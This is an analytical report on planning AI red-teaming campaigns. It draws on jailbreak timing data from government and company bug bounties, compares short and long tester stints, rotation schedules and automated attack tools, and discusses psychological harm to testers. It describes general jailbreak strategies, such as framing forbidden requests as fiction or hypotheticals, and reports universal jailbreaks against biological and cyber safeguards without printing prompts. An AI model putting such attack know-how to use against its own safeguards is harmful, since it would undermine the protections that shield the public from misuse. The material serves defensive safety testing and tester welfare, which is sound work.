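AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long experts needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but the first took ten minutes of expert time and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Testers given only one hour each with the second system might have found nothing, and the campaign's organisers might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

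Those hours would be far too long for some other systems. AISI found that some recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that protection varied even between requests on the same subject. It also expected a novice to need far longer than its experts for an attack like the seven-hour one. A manager therefore can't treat seven hours as standard, but a short trial with a few skilled testers would show whether the target is closer to the ten-minute system or the seven-hour one.

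Testers took longer in Anthropic's bug bounties, which paid outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how long testers said they spent developing their successful attacks. On an older system, the four attacks that worked on every target question took 27 hours on average. On a stronger one, the only such attack took 100 hours. On a third system, no attack worked on every question, but the high-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average.

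Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it reported spending 30 hours on it. The total is enough for about 58 people to spend 30 hours each, so one tester hired for a week would be unlikely to find a similar weakness.

Long times to success could also have two explanations. Some attacks may need a long build-up, in which the tester learns how the safeguards behave and combines several partial successes. Alternatively, each hour may carry the same small chance of success, so most people who succeed do so only after many hours. Ten people working ten hours each are as likely to succeed as one person working 100 if the chance is the same every hour, but they have no chance if the attack needs 20 hours of build-up.

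A log of testers' hours and findings could settle this, though the published averages can't. Suppose half of a campaign's hours came from testers in their first ten hours on the target. If every hour were equally likely to produce a finding, about half of the findings should come from those early hours. If only a tenth of them do, build-up probably matters, although people who stay longer may also be better testers. AISI's seven-hour attack is some evidence for build-up, because the testers had to develop a new method, whereas the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public.

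### Total hours and hours per person

Companies often publish a campaign's total hours, which don't show how long each person worked. Anthropic's first bounty on these safeguards drew 800 applications. The company invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active tester, with a range of 18 to 41. The programme lasted two months, according to Anthropic's announcement, so the average active tester spent about three hours a week on it, though some may have worked for an afternoon and others nearly full time.

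None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. By the end, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, 339 people had actively participated, four had passed every level and one had found a universal jailbreak. Dividing the 3,700 hours by the 339 participants gives an average of about 11 hours each.

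The second group had nearly twice as many people and succeeded in fewer total hours, but this is weak evidence for large teams with short stints because the tests were different. The first group had to get answers to ten forbidden questions from a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while the second had to pass eight levels. The difference in results may have come from the systems or the tasks rather than the number of people.

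The amount of testing done in an hour can also vary between campaigns. Participants in the public challenge sent about 81 messages an hour, and testers of the final system in the later study sent about 114 queries an hour, or one every 32 seconds. Few people can write new attacks that quickly, so at least some of them were probably resending prompts or using software. In the later study, experts outside the bounty used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks in a system that had withstood the bounty's testers. A team that writes every prompt by hand is unlikely to get the same results from the same number of hours.

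System cards and launch announcements in 2026 also give some figures. OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.5 card that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop an attack that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The card also describes other outside campaigns against the cyber safeguards but doesn't give hours or numbers of testers, so readers can't tell whether anyone in them spent as long as six hours on one attack.

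The cybersecurity company HEAL Security reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak before Anthropic released it in June 2026. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker announced that he had got past the safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed this. Even if Anthropic is right, the total doesn't show how the hours were divided among testers. A hundred people working ten hours each would be a good search for attacks that different people might stumble on, but 25 people working 40 hours each would be a better search for attacks that need a long build-up.

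Reporting results at several levels of effort would be more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for automated attackers, reporting for each number of attempts how often the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. A company could similarly report what share of human testers had succeeded after five, ten, 20 and 40 hours, and how many had worked that long.

### What bug bounties suggest about new people

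Long stints may find attacks that short ones can't, but research on software bug bounties suggests that one person's discoveries soon become rare. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied rewards in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They estimated how likely a researcher was to find a first, second or *k*th bug in the same programme:

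chance of a *k*th find ∝ *k*^−1.85

Within a single programme, a researcher's tenth find was about 1.4% as likely as the first. Counting each researcher's finds across all programmes gave an exponent of only −1.05, which makes the tenth about 9% as likely as the first. Researchers who moved between programmes kept finding bugs for longer.

Maillart and colleagues think each person brings a particular combination of skills and habits of thought to a piece of software. Once someone has found the bugs that suit them, the rest are much harder for that person to find, but a newcomer with a different background may find them easily. The researchers advise programmes to focus on recruiting new people, even if that means doing less to keep those who have already done well.

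The number of bugs was estimated to rise in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would have about 2.14 times as many bugs. This was a comparison between programmes, not an experiment, so doubling the number of researchers in a given programme might not have the same effect. For example, a company with a large, badly written website might attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find.

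The individual curve can also reflect people leaving rather than slowing down. Suppose 100 people each report one bug and leave, while two stay and report ten bugs each at a steady rate. Tenth finds would be very rare, although nobody had slowed down. People had good reasons to leave. The average number of discoveries fell after a programme's launch, and existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened, probably because researchers went where the easy bugs and rewards were.

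Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that their data set had no record of time spent, so the study can't show whether a researcher stopped finding bugs because of fatigue, fixation or saturation, or because they stopped looking. A salaried red-teamer can't leave for a better-paid target, so their results might fall more slowly, or they might spend longer without finding anything. The study supports bringing in new people, but it doesn't give a number of hours after which to replace the old ones.

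### Dividing 240 hours

The choice between a few long stints and many short ones depends on how quickly testers run out of ideas, how much training they need and whether the important attacks take a long time to build. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

A team has 240 hours to spend, including three hours of training for each tester. There are 100 strategies that work on the model, all equally easy to find. In *t* productive hours after training, one tester finds

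12 × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/15))

strategies, where *e* is about 2.718. The most that one tester will ever find is 12. The 15 sets the pace, so that after 15 productive hours the tester has found about 63% of those 12. At the start a tester finds a new strategy about every 75 minutes, but after 37 hours the next one takes around 15 hours.

Six testers could work 40 hours each. After training, each has 37 productive hours and finds about 11 of the 100 strategies. The team's total is less than 66 because testers will find some of the same ones. If their finds are independent, each tester has a 0.89 chance of missing a particular strategy, and the chance that all six miss it is 0.89⁶, or about 0.50. The team therefore finds about 50 strategies.

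Alternatively, 24 testers could work ten hours each. Each has seven productive hours and finds about 4.5 strategies. The chance that all 24 miss a particular strategy is about 0.33, so together they find about 67. This is more than the six testers find, even though training takes up 72 of the 240 hours instead of 18. The larger team finds more because its testers stop while they still have plenty of ideas, whereas the six spend most of their time with few left.

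If testers could find one more attack, but only after 20 productive hours on the target, all six long-stay testers would get that far, with 17 hours left to look for it, while none of the 24 short-stay testers would. If that attack would let someone misuse the model for any purpose they chose, it may matter more than the 17 extra strategies.

More training makes the larger team less attractive. The table shows roughly how many of the original 100 strategies each team finds, with an intermediate team for comparison.

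| Training per tester | 6 testers, 40 hours each | 12 testers, 20 hours each | 24 testers, 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 67 | 76 |
| 3 hours | 50 | 64 | 67 |
| 6 hours | 49 | 60 | 50 |
| 8 hours | 49 | 56 | 30 |

Extra training hardly affects the team of six because its testers have hours to spare. The team of 24 loses its advantage with six hours of training, and with eight, each tester has two hours left for attacks. The team of 12 does reasonably well throughout, although three hours of training leaves each tester with 17 hours, too few for the attack that needs 20.

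A campaign on cyber misuse might need a day of training to explain the tools and scoring rules, while one on rude answers from a shopping assistant might need half an hour. Microsoft advises organisers to allow learning time when they switch testers to a new kind of harm, so moving an existing tester also uses some of the budget.

Some strategies may be easier to find than others. If training again takes three hours, but 30 popular strategies account for two thirds of every tester's finds, testers duplicate each other's work more often. The team of six then finds about 44 strategies and the team of 24 finds about 56, so the larger team's lead shrinks from 17 strategies to 12.

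The result changes if the difficult strategies require experience. Suppose testers cannot find half of the 100 strategies until they have worked ten productive hours, and after that find only strategies from this harder half. The six testers still find about 50, including about 24 hard ones. The 24 testers find about 45, all easy. Adding testers therefore helps when a strategy is merely unlikely to occur to people, but the same testers need to stay longer when it takes a long time to learn enough to find it.

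Meetings and reports could change the answer again. The example treats every hour after training as productive, but Bach's testers spent only 39% of their working time in sessions. At that rate, the original 240 hours would give each of the six testers about 14 productive hours and each of the 24 fewer than three. The smaller team would find about 37 strategies and the larger about 38, so the larger team would have almost no advantage. Nobody on either team would reach the attack that needs 20 hours. A budget should therefore state how many of the paid hours testers will spend attacking the model.

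A mixed team avoids some of these problems. With three hours of training and no other overheads, two testers could work 40 hours each and 16 could work ten. Together they would find about 62 of the 100 strategies, five fewer than the 24 short-stay testers would find, and the two 40-hour testers would have time to look for the attack that needs 20 hours. One of those two might be ill or follow the wrong idea for a month, so a company that is mainly worried about such attacks should have more than two long-stay testers.

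The example also assumes that testers think independently. Twenty-four engineers from the same security course could have many of the same ideas, and the larger team would then find far fewer strategies than 67. In that case, recruiting a few people with different backgrounds would be better than adding engineers.

### A schedule to start from

The schedule below is a judgement based on this evidence. No study has tested it on red-teamers, and a team should expect to change it.

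| | Technical material, such as cyber misuse | Disturbing material, such as child abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 90 minutes | At most 45 minutes |
| Day | Two sessions, sometimes three | One session |
| Week | About ten sessions, or 15 hours | At most three sessions, on separate days |
| Campaign | Ten hours for most testers and 40 for a few | At most ten hours, with a review every week |

For technical work, the 90-minute session follows Bach's custom, and two sessions a day is what his team managed. Testers should be free to finish a conversation when the time is up and, as Bach allowed, to abandon an unproductive session for something else. The split between ten-hour and 40-hour testers follows the mixed team in the example. These totals include training but not meetings or reports. At 15 hours a week, 40 hours takes nearly three weeks.

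The limits for disturbing material are deliberately low and have less evidence behind them. Forty-five minutes was long enough to upset most of the Korean participants, so sessions should be no longer than that and preferably shorter. Testers should be able to stop at any time without losing pay. Those who reach ten hours should move to other work unless they want to continue and somebody qualified to judge their well-being agrees.

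After two weeks the log should contain enough data to adjust the technical schedule. If yield drops in the second session of the day and recovers by the next morning, one session a day may be enough. If the second session yields as much as the first, the team can try a third. The team should not change the schedule because of small differences, which could easily be due to chance.

The balance between short and long stints should depend on when testers make their discoveries. If most testers need half of their ten hours to become competent, the team should have fewer people and keep them longer. If the long-stay testers make their most serious discoveries after 20 hours, they should have more time, and perhaps more testers should join them on long stints. If they find nothing new for a week while people in their first few hours are still making discoveries, the remaining hours should go to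 newcomers. A major patch is another reason to bring in new testers, since it may allow easy attacks that nobody has tried.

The manager should reduce a tester's hours on disturbing material as soon as the tester sleeps badly, dreads the next session or asks for a change, even if that tester is finding more than anyone else. The manager should also not raise the limit on these hours in response to a high yield.

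## Rotating testers and handing routine attacks to automation

Microsoft's planning guide also suggests that organisers consider switching testers' assignments between rounds of a campaign, to "get diverse perspectives on each harm and maintain creativity". It cites no measurement of either benefit. Organisers who switch assignments should allow time for testers to learn the instructions for the new harm. The guide also recommends matching people to harms they know about, such as security experts to jailbreaks, which conflicts with rotation because switching assignments would eventually move those experts to other harms.

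### Four kinds of rotation

A tester can move to a different harm on the same system, for example from making the publisher's chatbot name the murderer to making it insult its readers. This should help with fixation, because the tester can't use the confession letter to get insults. It also reduces exposure to disturbing material if the new harm is milder. It does little to reduce fatigue, since the tester still spends as many hours attacking, although the change may relieve boredom.

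Testers who move to another model, or to another feature of the same product, still work on the same harm but with a new target. This protects less against fixation, because they can reuse their favourite tricks, and if those still work, they have even less reason to think of others. The move also leaves their exposure to the harm and their fatigue unchanged.

A tester can also alternate attacks with other work, such as writing reports or triaging findings (sorting them by seriousness). Easier work gives some rest, and time away from a problem may help the tester stop fixating on one approach. Switching tasks reduces exposure to harmful content only if the other work involves different material.

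Finally, the team can put a different person on the target. The new tester has no habits with that target, so the campaign gets past the previous tester's fixation. Whether the previous tester recovers from fatigue, however, depends on their next assignment. Total exposure stays the same, but more people share it.

### Switching tasks and setting problems aside

The best-known evidence for switching comes from experiments that Jackson Lu, Modupe Akinola and Malia Mason published in 2017. They gave people two creative tasks and a fixed amount of time. One group had to alternate continually between the tasks, another switched whenever they liked, and a third switched once, halfway through. The group that alternated continually did best, both on tasks that called for many ideas and on problems with one right answer. In further experiments, most people did not choose continual switching, even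 though they had an incentive to pick the schedule that would make them most creative.

The researchers think switching works partly by reducing fixation. In Columbia Business School's *Stop stressing so much about multitasking*, they say people who get into a groove are often "generating different versions of the same basic idea".

Later results are mixed. FORRT's *"Switching On" creativity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication attempt, published in 2025, which succeeded. But *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving* (Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh, 2024) did not reproduce part of the effect. Participants looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "match" for "stick", "maker" and "point". Switching did not help them solve more of these puzzles, although it may have made them faster and widened their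 search.

The same paper describes a 1998 experiment that supports bringing in new people. In one puzzle, participants had to find a word that goes with "stolen", "tax" and "private". The answer is "property", but baseball followers are likely to think of a stolen base. People who knew baseball terms did worse on such puzzles than people who didn't. A trick that worked on last year's model could mislead an experienced red-teamer in the same way.

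Psychologists call the gain from setting a problem aside *incubation*. Sio and Ormerod combined 117 studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) and found a benefit, especially for tasks that call for many ideas. The benefit was larger when people had worked on the problem longer before the break, and smaller when they did demanding work during it. For one kind of word puzzle, an easy task during the break helped more than rest.

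If this carries over to red-teaming, testers should work on a target until they are properly stuck, then do something undemanding, such as tidying up reports, before starting on another difficult target. None of these experiments involved red-teamers. The switching experiments also alternated tasks over a short period, while a rota might change assignments once a fortnight, so they are better evidence for giving a tester two targets in one day, with a session on each, than for moving people between teams.

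### What rotation costs

A tester who moves to a new area has to learn what counts as a violation there, and often has to learn new tools. The team also loses expertise. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports that content moderators build up knowledge of particular subjects over time, such as how to recognise terrorist material, and make better decisions as a result. A red-teamer who changes subject every two weeks may never develop that knowledge.

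Rotation can also cut short an attack that takes a long time to develop. One of Anthropic's bounty testers needed 30 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability. Someone working ten hours a week and rotated after two weeks would have had to abandon that attack after 20 hours or leave it to a tester who first had to understand it.

Sharing the worst material among testers exposes more people to it. This reduces the total harm if a tester's second ten hours do more damage than the first ten, but increases it if the first hour does most of the damage. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies, found that their well-being was correlated with the type and amount of exposure, but this correlation doesn't show which pattern is right.

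Rotation without a plan can be unfair too. A red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described a team that tested for pornographic content and was mostly male at first. Men who expressed discomfort moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually assigned all of this testing to them. Each reassignment may have seemed like a kindness to the man concerned. A written rota makes it easier to notice when work is shifting onto one group, particularly if it records who declined an assignment and who took it instead.

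### A six-week rota

Suppose six testers have six weeks to cover cyber misuse, fraud and self-harm, with two people on each. The rota below moves only one of each pair at a time. Moving everybody every two weeks would be simplest, but each area would then lose both of its experienced testers at once.

| | Cyber misuse | Fraud | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | Ana, Ben | Chloe, Dev | Emil, Fay |
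| Weeks 3–4 | Ana, Fay (new) | Chloe, Ben (new) | Emil, Dev (new) |
| Weeks 5–6 | Fay, Emil (new) | Ben, Ana (new) | Dev, Chloe (new) |

Each tester has one four-week stint and one two-week stint. On cyber misuse and fraud, each tester attacks for about ten hours a week, so a long stint is 40 hours and leaves time for attacks that need a build-up. A short stint is 20 hours, twice the ten suggested for most testers, because a team of six soon runs out of new people.

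Each tester assigned to self-harm has three 45-minute sessions a week, including write-up time. Emil and Dev each do nine hours over four weeks, and Fay and Chloe each do four and a half over two. If the same pair had stayed on self-harm throughout, each would have done 13.5 hours, which is over the suggested limit of ten. An hour of training on examples of the material would bring Emil and Dev exactly to the limit. Ana and Ben never work on self-harm, so the rota has room for two people who would rather not do that work.

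The pair testing self-harm have time left over, which they can spend checking and writing up fraud findings. Reading other people's fraud attacks won't influence their own, because Emil and Fay never attack the fraud area, and Dev and Chloe finish with it before they start on self-harm.

If each move into cyber misuse or fraud requires three hours of learning and each move into self-harm testing requires one, the six moves take 14 hours, about 5% of the 267 hours of attacks in the plan. Moving everybody every two weeks would raise the total to 28 hours, expose all six testers to the self-harm material and leave nobody with more than 20 hours on any target. A tester who is halfway through a promising attack should be able to postpone a move by a week, even if that disrupts the rotation schedule.

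The rota is an illustration, and no study has tested it. A team should rotate its cyber testers less often if they need a week to learn their tools. It should rotate people more often if the log shows that new testers keep finding strategies their partners missed.

### Attack first, read later

The departing tester should write the handover note in two parts. The first, which the newcomer gets on arrival, explains how to reach the system, what counts as a violation, how to record an attempt and what kind of material to expect. The second lists the strategies tried so far, including the failures, and describes any unfinished attack in enough detail for someone to continue it. The newcomer opens the second part only after about five hours of attacks, and until then the partner who stayed doesn't offer tips.

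The delay should keep the newcomer from copying earlier attacks the way the engineers in the design experiments copied the drawing. Even ordinary instructions may narrow what a tester tries, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that the instructions people receive tend to be long and specific to a subject. The practical part of the note should therefore be short and contain no sample attacks.

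Microsoft's guide instead recommends a shared spreadsheet, partly so that testers can get ideas from each other's examples and avoid duplicating them. A newcomer who reads everything after five hours still gets both benefits, but will probably repeat some known attacks before then. The repetition has some value because it shows the team which weaknesses a stranger finds quickly.

Five hours would be longer than Chloe's whole stint on the self-harm material. A newcomer to that material might attack for one session before reading the rest of the note, because rediscovering known attacks is a poor reason to expose someone to more of it.

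### Handing over the repetition

Much of the work that tires or bores testers can be automated. Once a tester has used a confession letter to get the murderer's name, a program can write diary, speech and ballad versions of the attack and send each one 50 times.

In the simplest form of automation, a program sends a prepared list of prompts to every new version of the model. Meta did this with the prompts that had broken earlier versions of Llama 2. Testers can use such a list to check whether a patch has stopped known attacks, but not to find new strategies.

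PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that Bullwinkel and colleagues use at Microsoft, lets a tester set a goal and pick from several components. Some supply ready-made prompts or rewrite a prompt, for instance in code. Others run a whole attack automatically or score the model's answers. The team adopted PyRIT because they had too many products to test entirely by hand, and they credit it with finding serious vulnerabilities faster and covering more kinds of risk. They give no figures for how it affected their testers' hours or tiredness. They insist that PyRIT should not replace people, who are still needed to decide which risks matter, design attacks on a whole system and define new kinds of harm.

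Newer tools choose the attacks as well. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* has more than 45 attack strategies, and an AI agent selects among them once the tester has described the goal. Its developers finished a case study in about three hours, but they used a limited set of strategies and goals. They have not compared the agent's choices with an expert's, and they acknowledge that no fixed catalogue can cover every attack.

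*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep the catalogue growing. One agent searches for recent research papers on jailbreaks, turns promising methods into code and revises any that succeed in fewer than 30% of trial attacks. A second agent picks and combines methods according to how well they have worked before. Across 314 categories of risk, the system's test cases were as varied as those in human-compiled benchmarks. But those benchmarks are fixed collections of harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system can match the range of strategies a human team might invent. Its new methods also come from published research or from combining published ideas, so it still depends on people to invent attacks and write them up.

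### People and programs on the same challenges

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Dreadnode, a company that makes red-teaming tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Dreadnode's public practice site over 400 days. The site sets challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But on some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual users were about five times as fast.

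The gap in success is probably partly due to persistence and skill. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a program to do it may have been better attackers anyway. The researchers also had to infer from the logs who was using a program. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who tried three prompts out of curiosity and left counted as a manual failure. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer.

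The speed comparison may make automation look slower than it is. In more than half of the cases that involved a program, the user had also worked by hand. Some users may have turned to automation only after getting stuck, and the recorded time began with their first attempt.

Open competitions can introduce a different bias. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that many entrants are inexperienced or submit spam, so comparing a program with the average human entrant can make people look worse than they are. Counting attempts can make the program look worse than it is, because it may need thousands more attempts than a person and still finish sooner.

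Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that its agent came second overall in a test of breaking into a real organisation's network, ahead of 90% of the human participants. Breaking into networks differs from red-teaming an AI model, but the result suggests that automation can do more than repeat old prompts.

Even a fair contest of this kind would not show which side finds more strategies over six weeks, because a practice challenge ends as soon as the user gets the secret. The aim of a campaign is to find as many different ways of getting it as possible.

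### Trained attackers narrow too

Automated attackers don't get tired, but some do start repeating themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes an attacker that sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again, discarding attacks that fail and pushing harder on those that work. Testers with fixation do much the same. Two papers by a Microsoft researcher, both from November 2026, measured what can happen when a developer trains a much smaller attacker only to succeed.

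In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each of 12 rounds trained the attacker twice and the target once. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and its only reward was for attacks that worked. The paper measures variety as

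variety retained = average distance between attacks on the same request now ÷ the same average before training

In one run, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, so the attacker kept 60% of its variety. On fresh sets of attacks after the final round, the attackers in the three runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their variety. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original target rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

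In two of the runs, variety rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline. The most common strategy also changed. Before training, most of the few successful attacks asked for the forbidden content in another format, such as a list or a translation. By the end, 63% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical case, which is the same idea as the murderer's confession letter.

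The attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike, which accounts for part of the fall. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final figures to about 70%. Nobody sorted the attacks into strategies by hand, so the paper doesn't show how many strategies the attacker lost. The researcher also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which may have made the fall look more certain than it is.

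In a second paper, Tava investigated why the attacker's attacks became less varied. Variety fell by about half even when the target never changed. In a single run at half the learning speed, the attacker kept 71% of its variety, but its attacks worked less often.

The most likely cause is the reward. From the first round of training, successful attacks resembled each other more than attacks in general did. An attack similar to an earlier success was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work, so a program rewarded only for success would drift towards what had already worked. By the end of the run against a learning target, more than four fifths of the attacks began with the same four words, although attacks with other openings worked almost as often (52% of the time, compared with 62%).

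*PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers trained with a reward for variety could earn it by rewording a few strategies without finding new ones, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers earned more by swapping words in a template. The paper proposes rewarding new strategies instead. The system keeps a record of the strategies that have already worked and gives the attacker a higher reward for an attack that differs from them. It updates the record during training, because the attacker could otherwise settle on strategies missing from the first version.

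A red team can rotate its automated attackers as well as its people. If one attacker's prompts start to look alike, the team could go back to an earlier copy, switch to an attacker with a different design, or give it a strategy that a person has just found. Changing only the target is less promising, since this just delayed the loss of variety in Tava's experiment.

### What automation leaves for people

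Automation should spare testers some disturbing material, but it can also make such material a larger share of what they still read. For example, a tester might read 100 answers a day, 20 of them disturbing, before the company introduces a program that settles the obvious cases and passes on only the doubtful ones. If the manager keeps the quota at 100, and 60 of the doubtful answers are disturbing, the tester will read three times as many disturbing answers in the same working hours.

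Zhang and colleagues treat the history of content moderation as a warning about automation. Social media companies automated much of the work to cut costs and handle more posts. The researchers think this may have led to harsher treatment of the remaining moderators, who had to keep up with faster systems without more support. Automated filters also flagged harmless posts by mistake, which gave people more to review.

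Language models score hate speech and explicit sexual content fairly well, so a program can take over some of the most unpleasant reading. The answers that still need an expert are often difficult rather than upsetting. But Bullwinkel and colleagues also test how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and they believe only people can fully assess those conversations. Automation may therefore greatly help people who test for hate speech but hardly help those who test for self-harm.

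Zhang and colleagues want automated tools that build testers' skills and leave them in control. For example, a program could produce variations on a prompt that an expert has written, or make a realistic image look like a drawing before anyone examines it. New testers could train on material that gradually becomes more severe. These proposals are untested, and some of the moderators in the group's earlier research had tools for limiting exposure but struggled to fit them into their work.

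Whether automation brings relief depends mostly on how the manager uses the time it saves. The quota should fall when a program takes over the easy cases, and the log should record both the hours each tester works and the number of disturbing answers they read. Testers may also benefit from keeping some routine work, because easy tasks between harder ones seem to help with creative problems. If programs do all the routine work, testers will spend the whole day on invention and difficult judgements.

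Another objection is that automation hides the people who still do the work. Pendse and colleagues compare red-teamers with content moderators, whose work technology companies tend to play down. Moderators often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and companies encourage or require red-teamers to keep their discoveries confidential. *AURA* describes a common assumption that experts do the work first, then crowdworkers and offshore vendors take over, and eventually a program replaces them all. A company that expects to need its testers for only another year has little reason to train or look after them.

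It would help if a company that announces a million automated attacks also reported how many hours people spent writing the original prompts, checking the program's scores and reading the answers it could not classify.

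## Psychological harm from playing the attacker

Content moderators judge material that other people have posted. Red-teamers can spend the day with much the same material, but they try to get a model to produce it, often by pretending to be someone who wants it. Some researchers think this causes harm beyond that of seeing the material. Apart from the 45-minute Korean study, the only evidence on red-teamers is a few first-hand accounts and one small study, so researchers also rely on larger surveys of moderators.

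### How the work might cause harm

In January 2024 Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a law-firm partner who specialises in AI governance, described their own red-teaming in the *Boston Globe*. They wrote that they expected to remember "that dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair" for far too long, in a passage that Pendse and colleagues reprint. The Boston radio station WBUR (2024) interviewed them the next month and reported that the work had led some red-teamers to call for more support.

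An image that keeps coming back is a typical result of exposure. People who regularly deal with others' suffering, such as police officers and social workers, can develop *secondary traumatic stress* even if they were never in danger themselves. The symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive thoughts and a constant feeling of being on guard. Anyone who sees the material could develop these symptoms, whether or not they asked a model to make it.

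Red-teamers also have to play a role. One quoted in *AURA* had to "dive into white supremacist blogs", absorb the way people talked there and bring it back to the team. Pendse and colleagues note that some content moderators took on fringe views after seeing them repeatedly, and suggest that something similar could happen to people who practise expressing such views.

When a developer blocks one attack, the tester has to imagine the next, so the work "never will be finished", as Selinger and Leong wrote. Pendse and colleagues compare testers to therapists and social workers, who can develop *compassion fatigue*, a loss of compassion caused by their job, when cases keep coming and their work seems to make little difference. One person in the *AURA* survey reported feeling less empathy and compassion, but it's unclear from the study whether that person did any red-teaming.

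Testers can feel bad even when they succeed. A tester who gets a model to write a convincing message from an abuser to a child has done the job well, but the message exists because the tester asked for it. The tester might suffer *moral injury*, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something against one's own moral beliefs. *AURA* reports that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they "could feel about themselves" for making it produce harmful output. Pendse and colleagues repeat this without the word "could", which presents a possibility as a general rule. *AURA* didn't measure anyone's skill, and only seven of its 22 interviewees did any red-teaming.

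Part of the guilt may come from having thought of the attack. Another *AURA* interviewee liked working from a prepared list of prompts because the thought "I didn't come up with this" was reassuring. The list didn't make the answers any milder, so for this tester at least, inventing prompts was a burden on top of reading the answers.

### Producing harm in conversation

Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labor" and argue that it carries risks that content moderation doesn't, because a tester repeatedly works with the model to create something harmful. In other settings, people who take an active part in causing harm seem to suffer for it in ways that exposure alone doesn't explain. People can also react to simulated harm with real stress, even when they know that nobody is being hurt. Pendse and colleagues conclude that employers should protect red-teamers' mental health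 just as they give firefighters protective clothing.

The argument depends on comparing people who write attacks with people who only read the same conversations, which nobody seems to have done. Anthropic came close, but it published well-being figures for its reviewers, not its attackers. A small experiment with fairly mild material could test the difference. If the writers ended up more upset than the readers, the writing itself would be the likely cause.

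Playing the attacker could be less harmful than moderating content, because attackers usually know which subject is coming and can often decide how far to push a conversation. A moderator opens the next item in the queue without knowing whether it is spam or a beheading.

### Actors, soldiers and a virtual victim

Since direct evidence is lacking, Pendse and colleagues draw on research into other people who act out harm or cause it.

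Actors are the closest match for red-teamers who role-play attackers. In one example, actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer in medical training began to have the same symptoms in daily life. Other actors had their characters' nightmares or confused the characters' thoughts with their own. These cases show that a role can affect someone outside work, but not how often, and most actors may never have the problem. The actors in the medical example also played patients, whereas red-teamers play people who harm others. An actor uses their whole body and may play the same character for months, while a red-teamer types and may play a fraudster and a stalker on the same day.

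Red-teaming could be worse than acting in one respect, because a red-teamer usually has to plan the crime as well, while an actor who plays a murderer can tell themselves that somebody else wrote the murder. Pendse and colleagues mention testers who worry that their work reflects a "sinister" imagination.

Research on soldiers more directly addresses the difference between seeing violence and committing it. Several studies of American veterans found more PTSD symptoms among those who had killed someone in war, even after the researchers adjusted for each veteran's exposure to violence. But these veterans had killed real people and could not undo it, whereas a red-teamer's victim is imaginary and the exercise is meant to protect real people. Pendse and colleagues also cite the higher rates of depression and anxiety among slaughterhouse workers, but these workers kill real animals.

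Red-teaming may not go against a tester's moral beliefs. Someone who thinks that finding flaws protects the public approves of the work, even if it is unpleasant. They may feel differently if they report that a model encourages teenagers to harm themselves and the company releases it anyway. Their guilt would then come from failing to prevent harm, and would depend more on the employer's response than on the role-play. Moderators, who don't play the attacker, could also suffer moral injury, because the definition by the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues, which Pendse and colleagues quote, includes "bearing witness" to acts that go against a person's moral beliefs.

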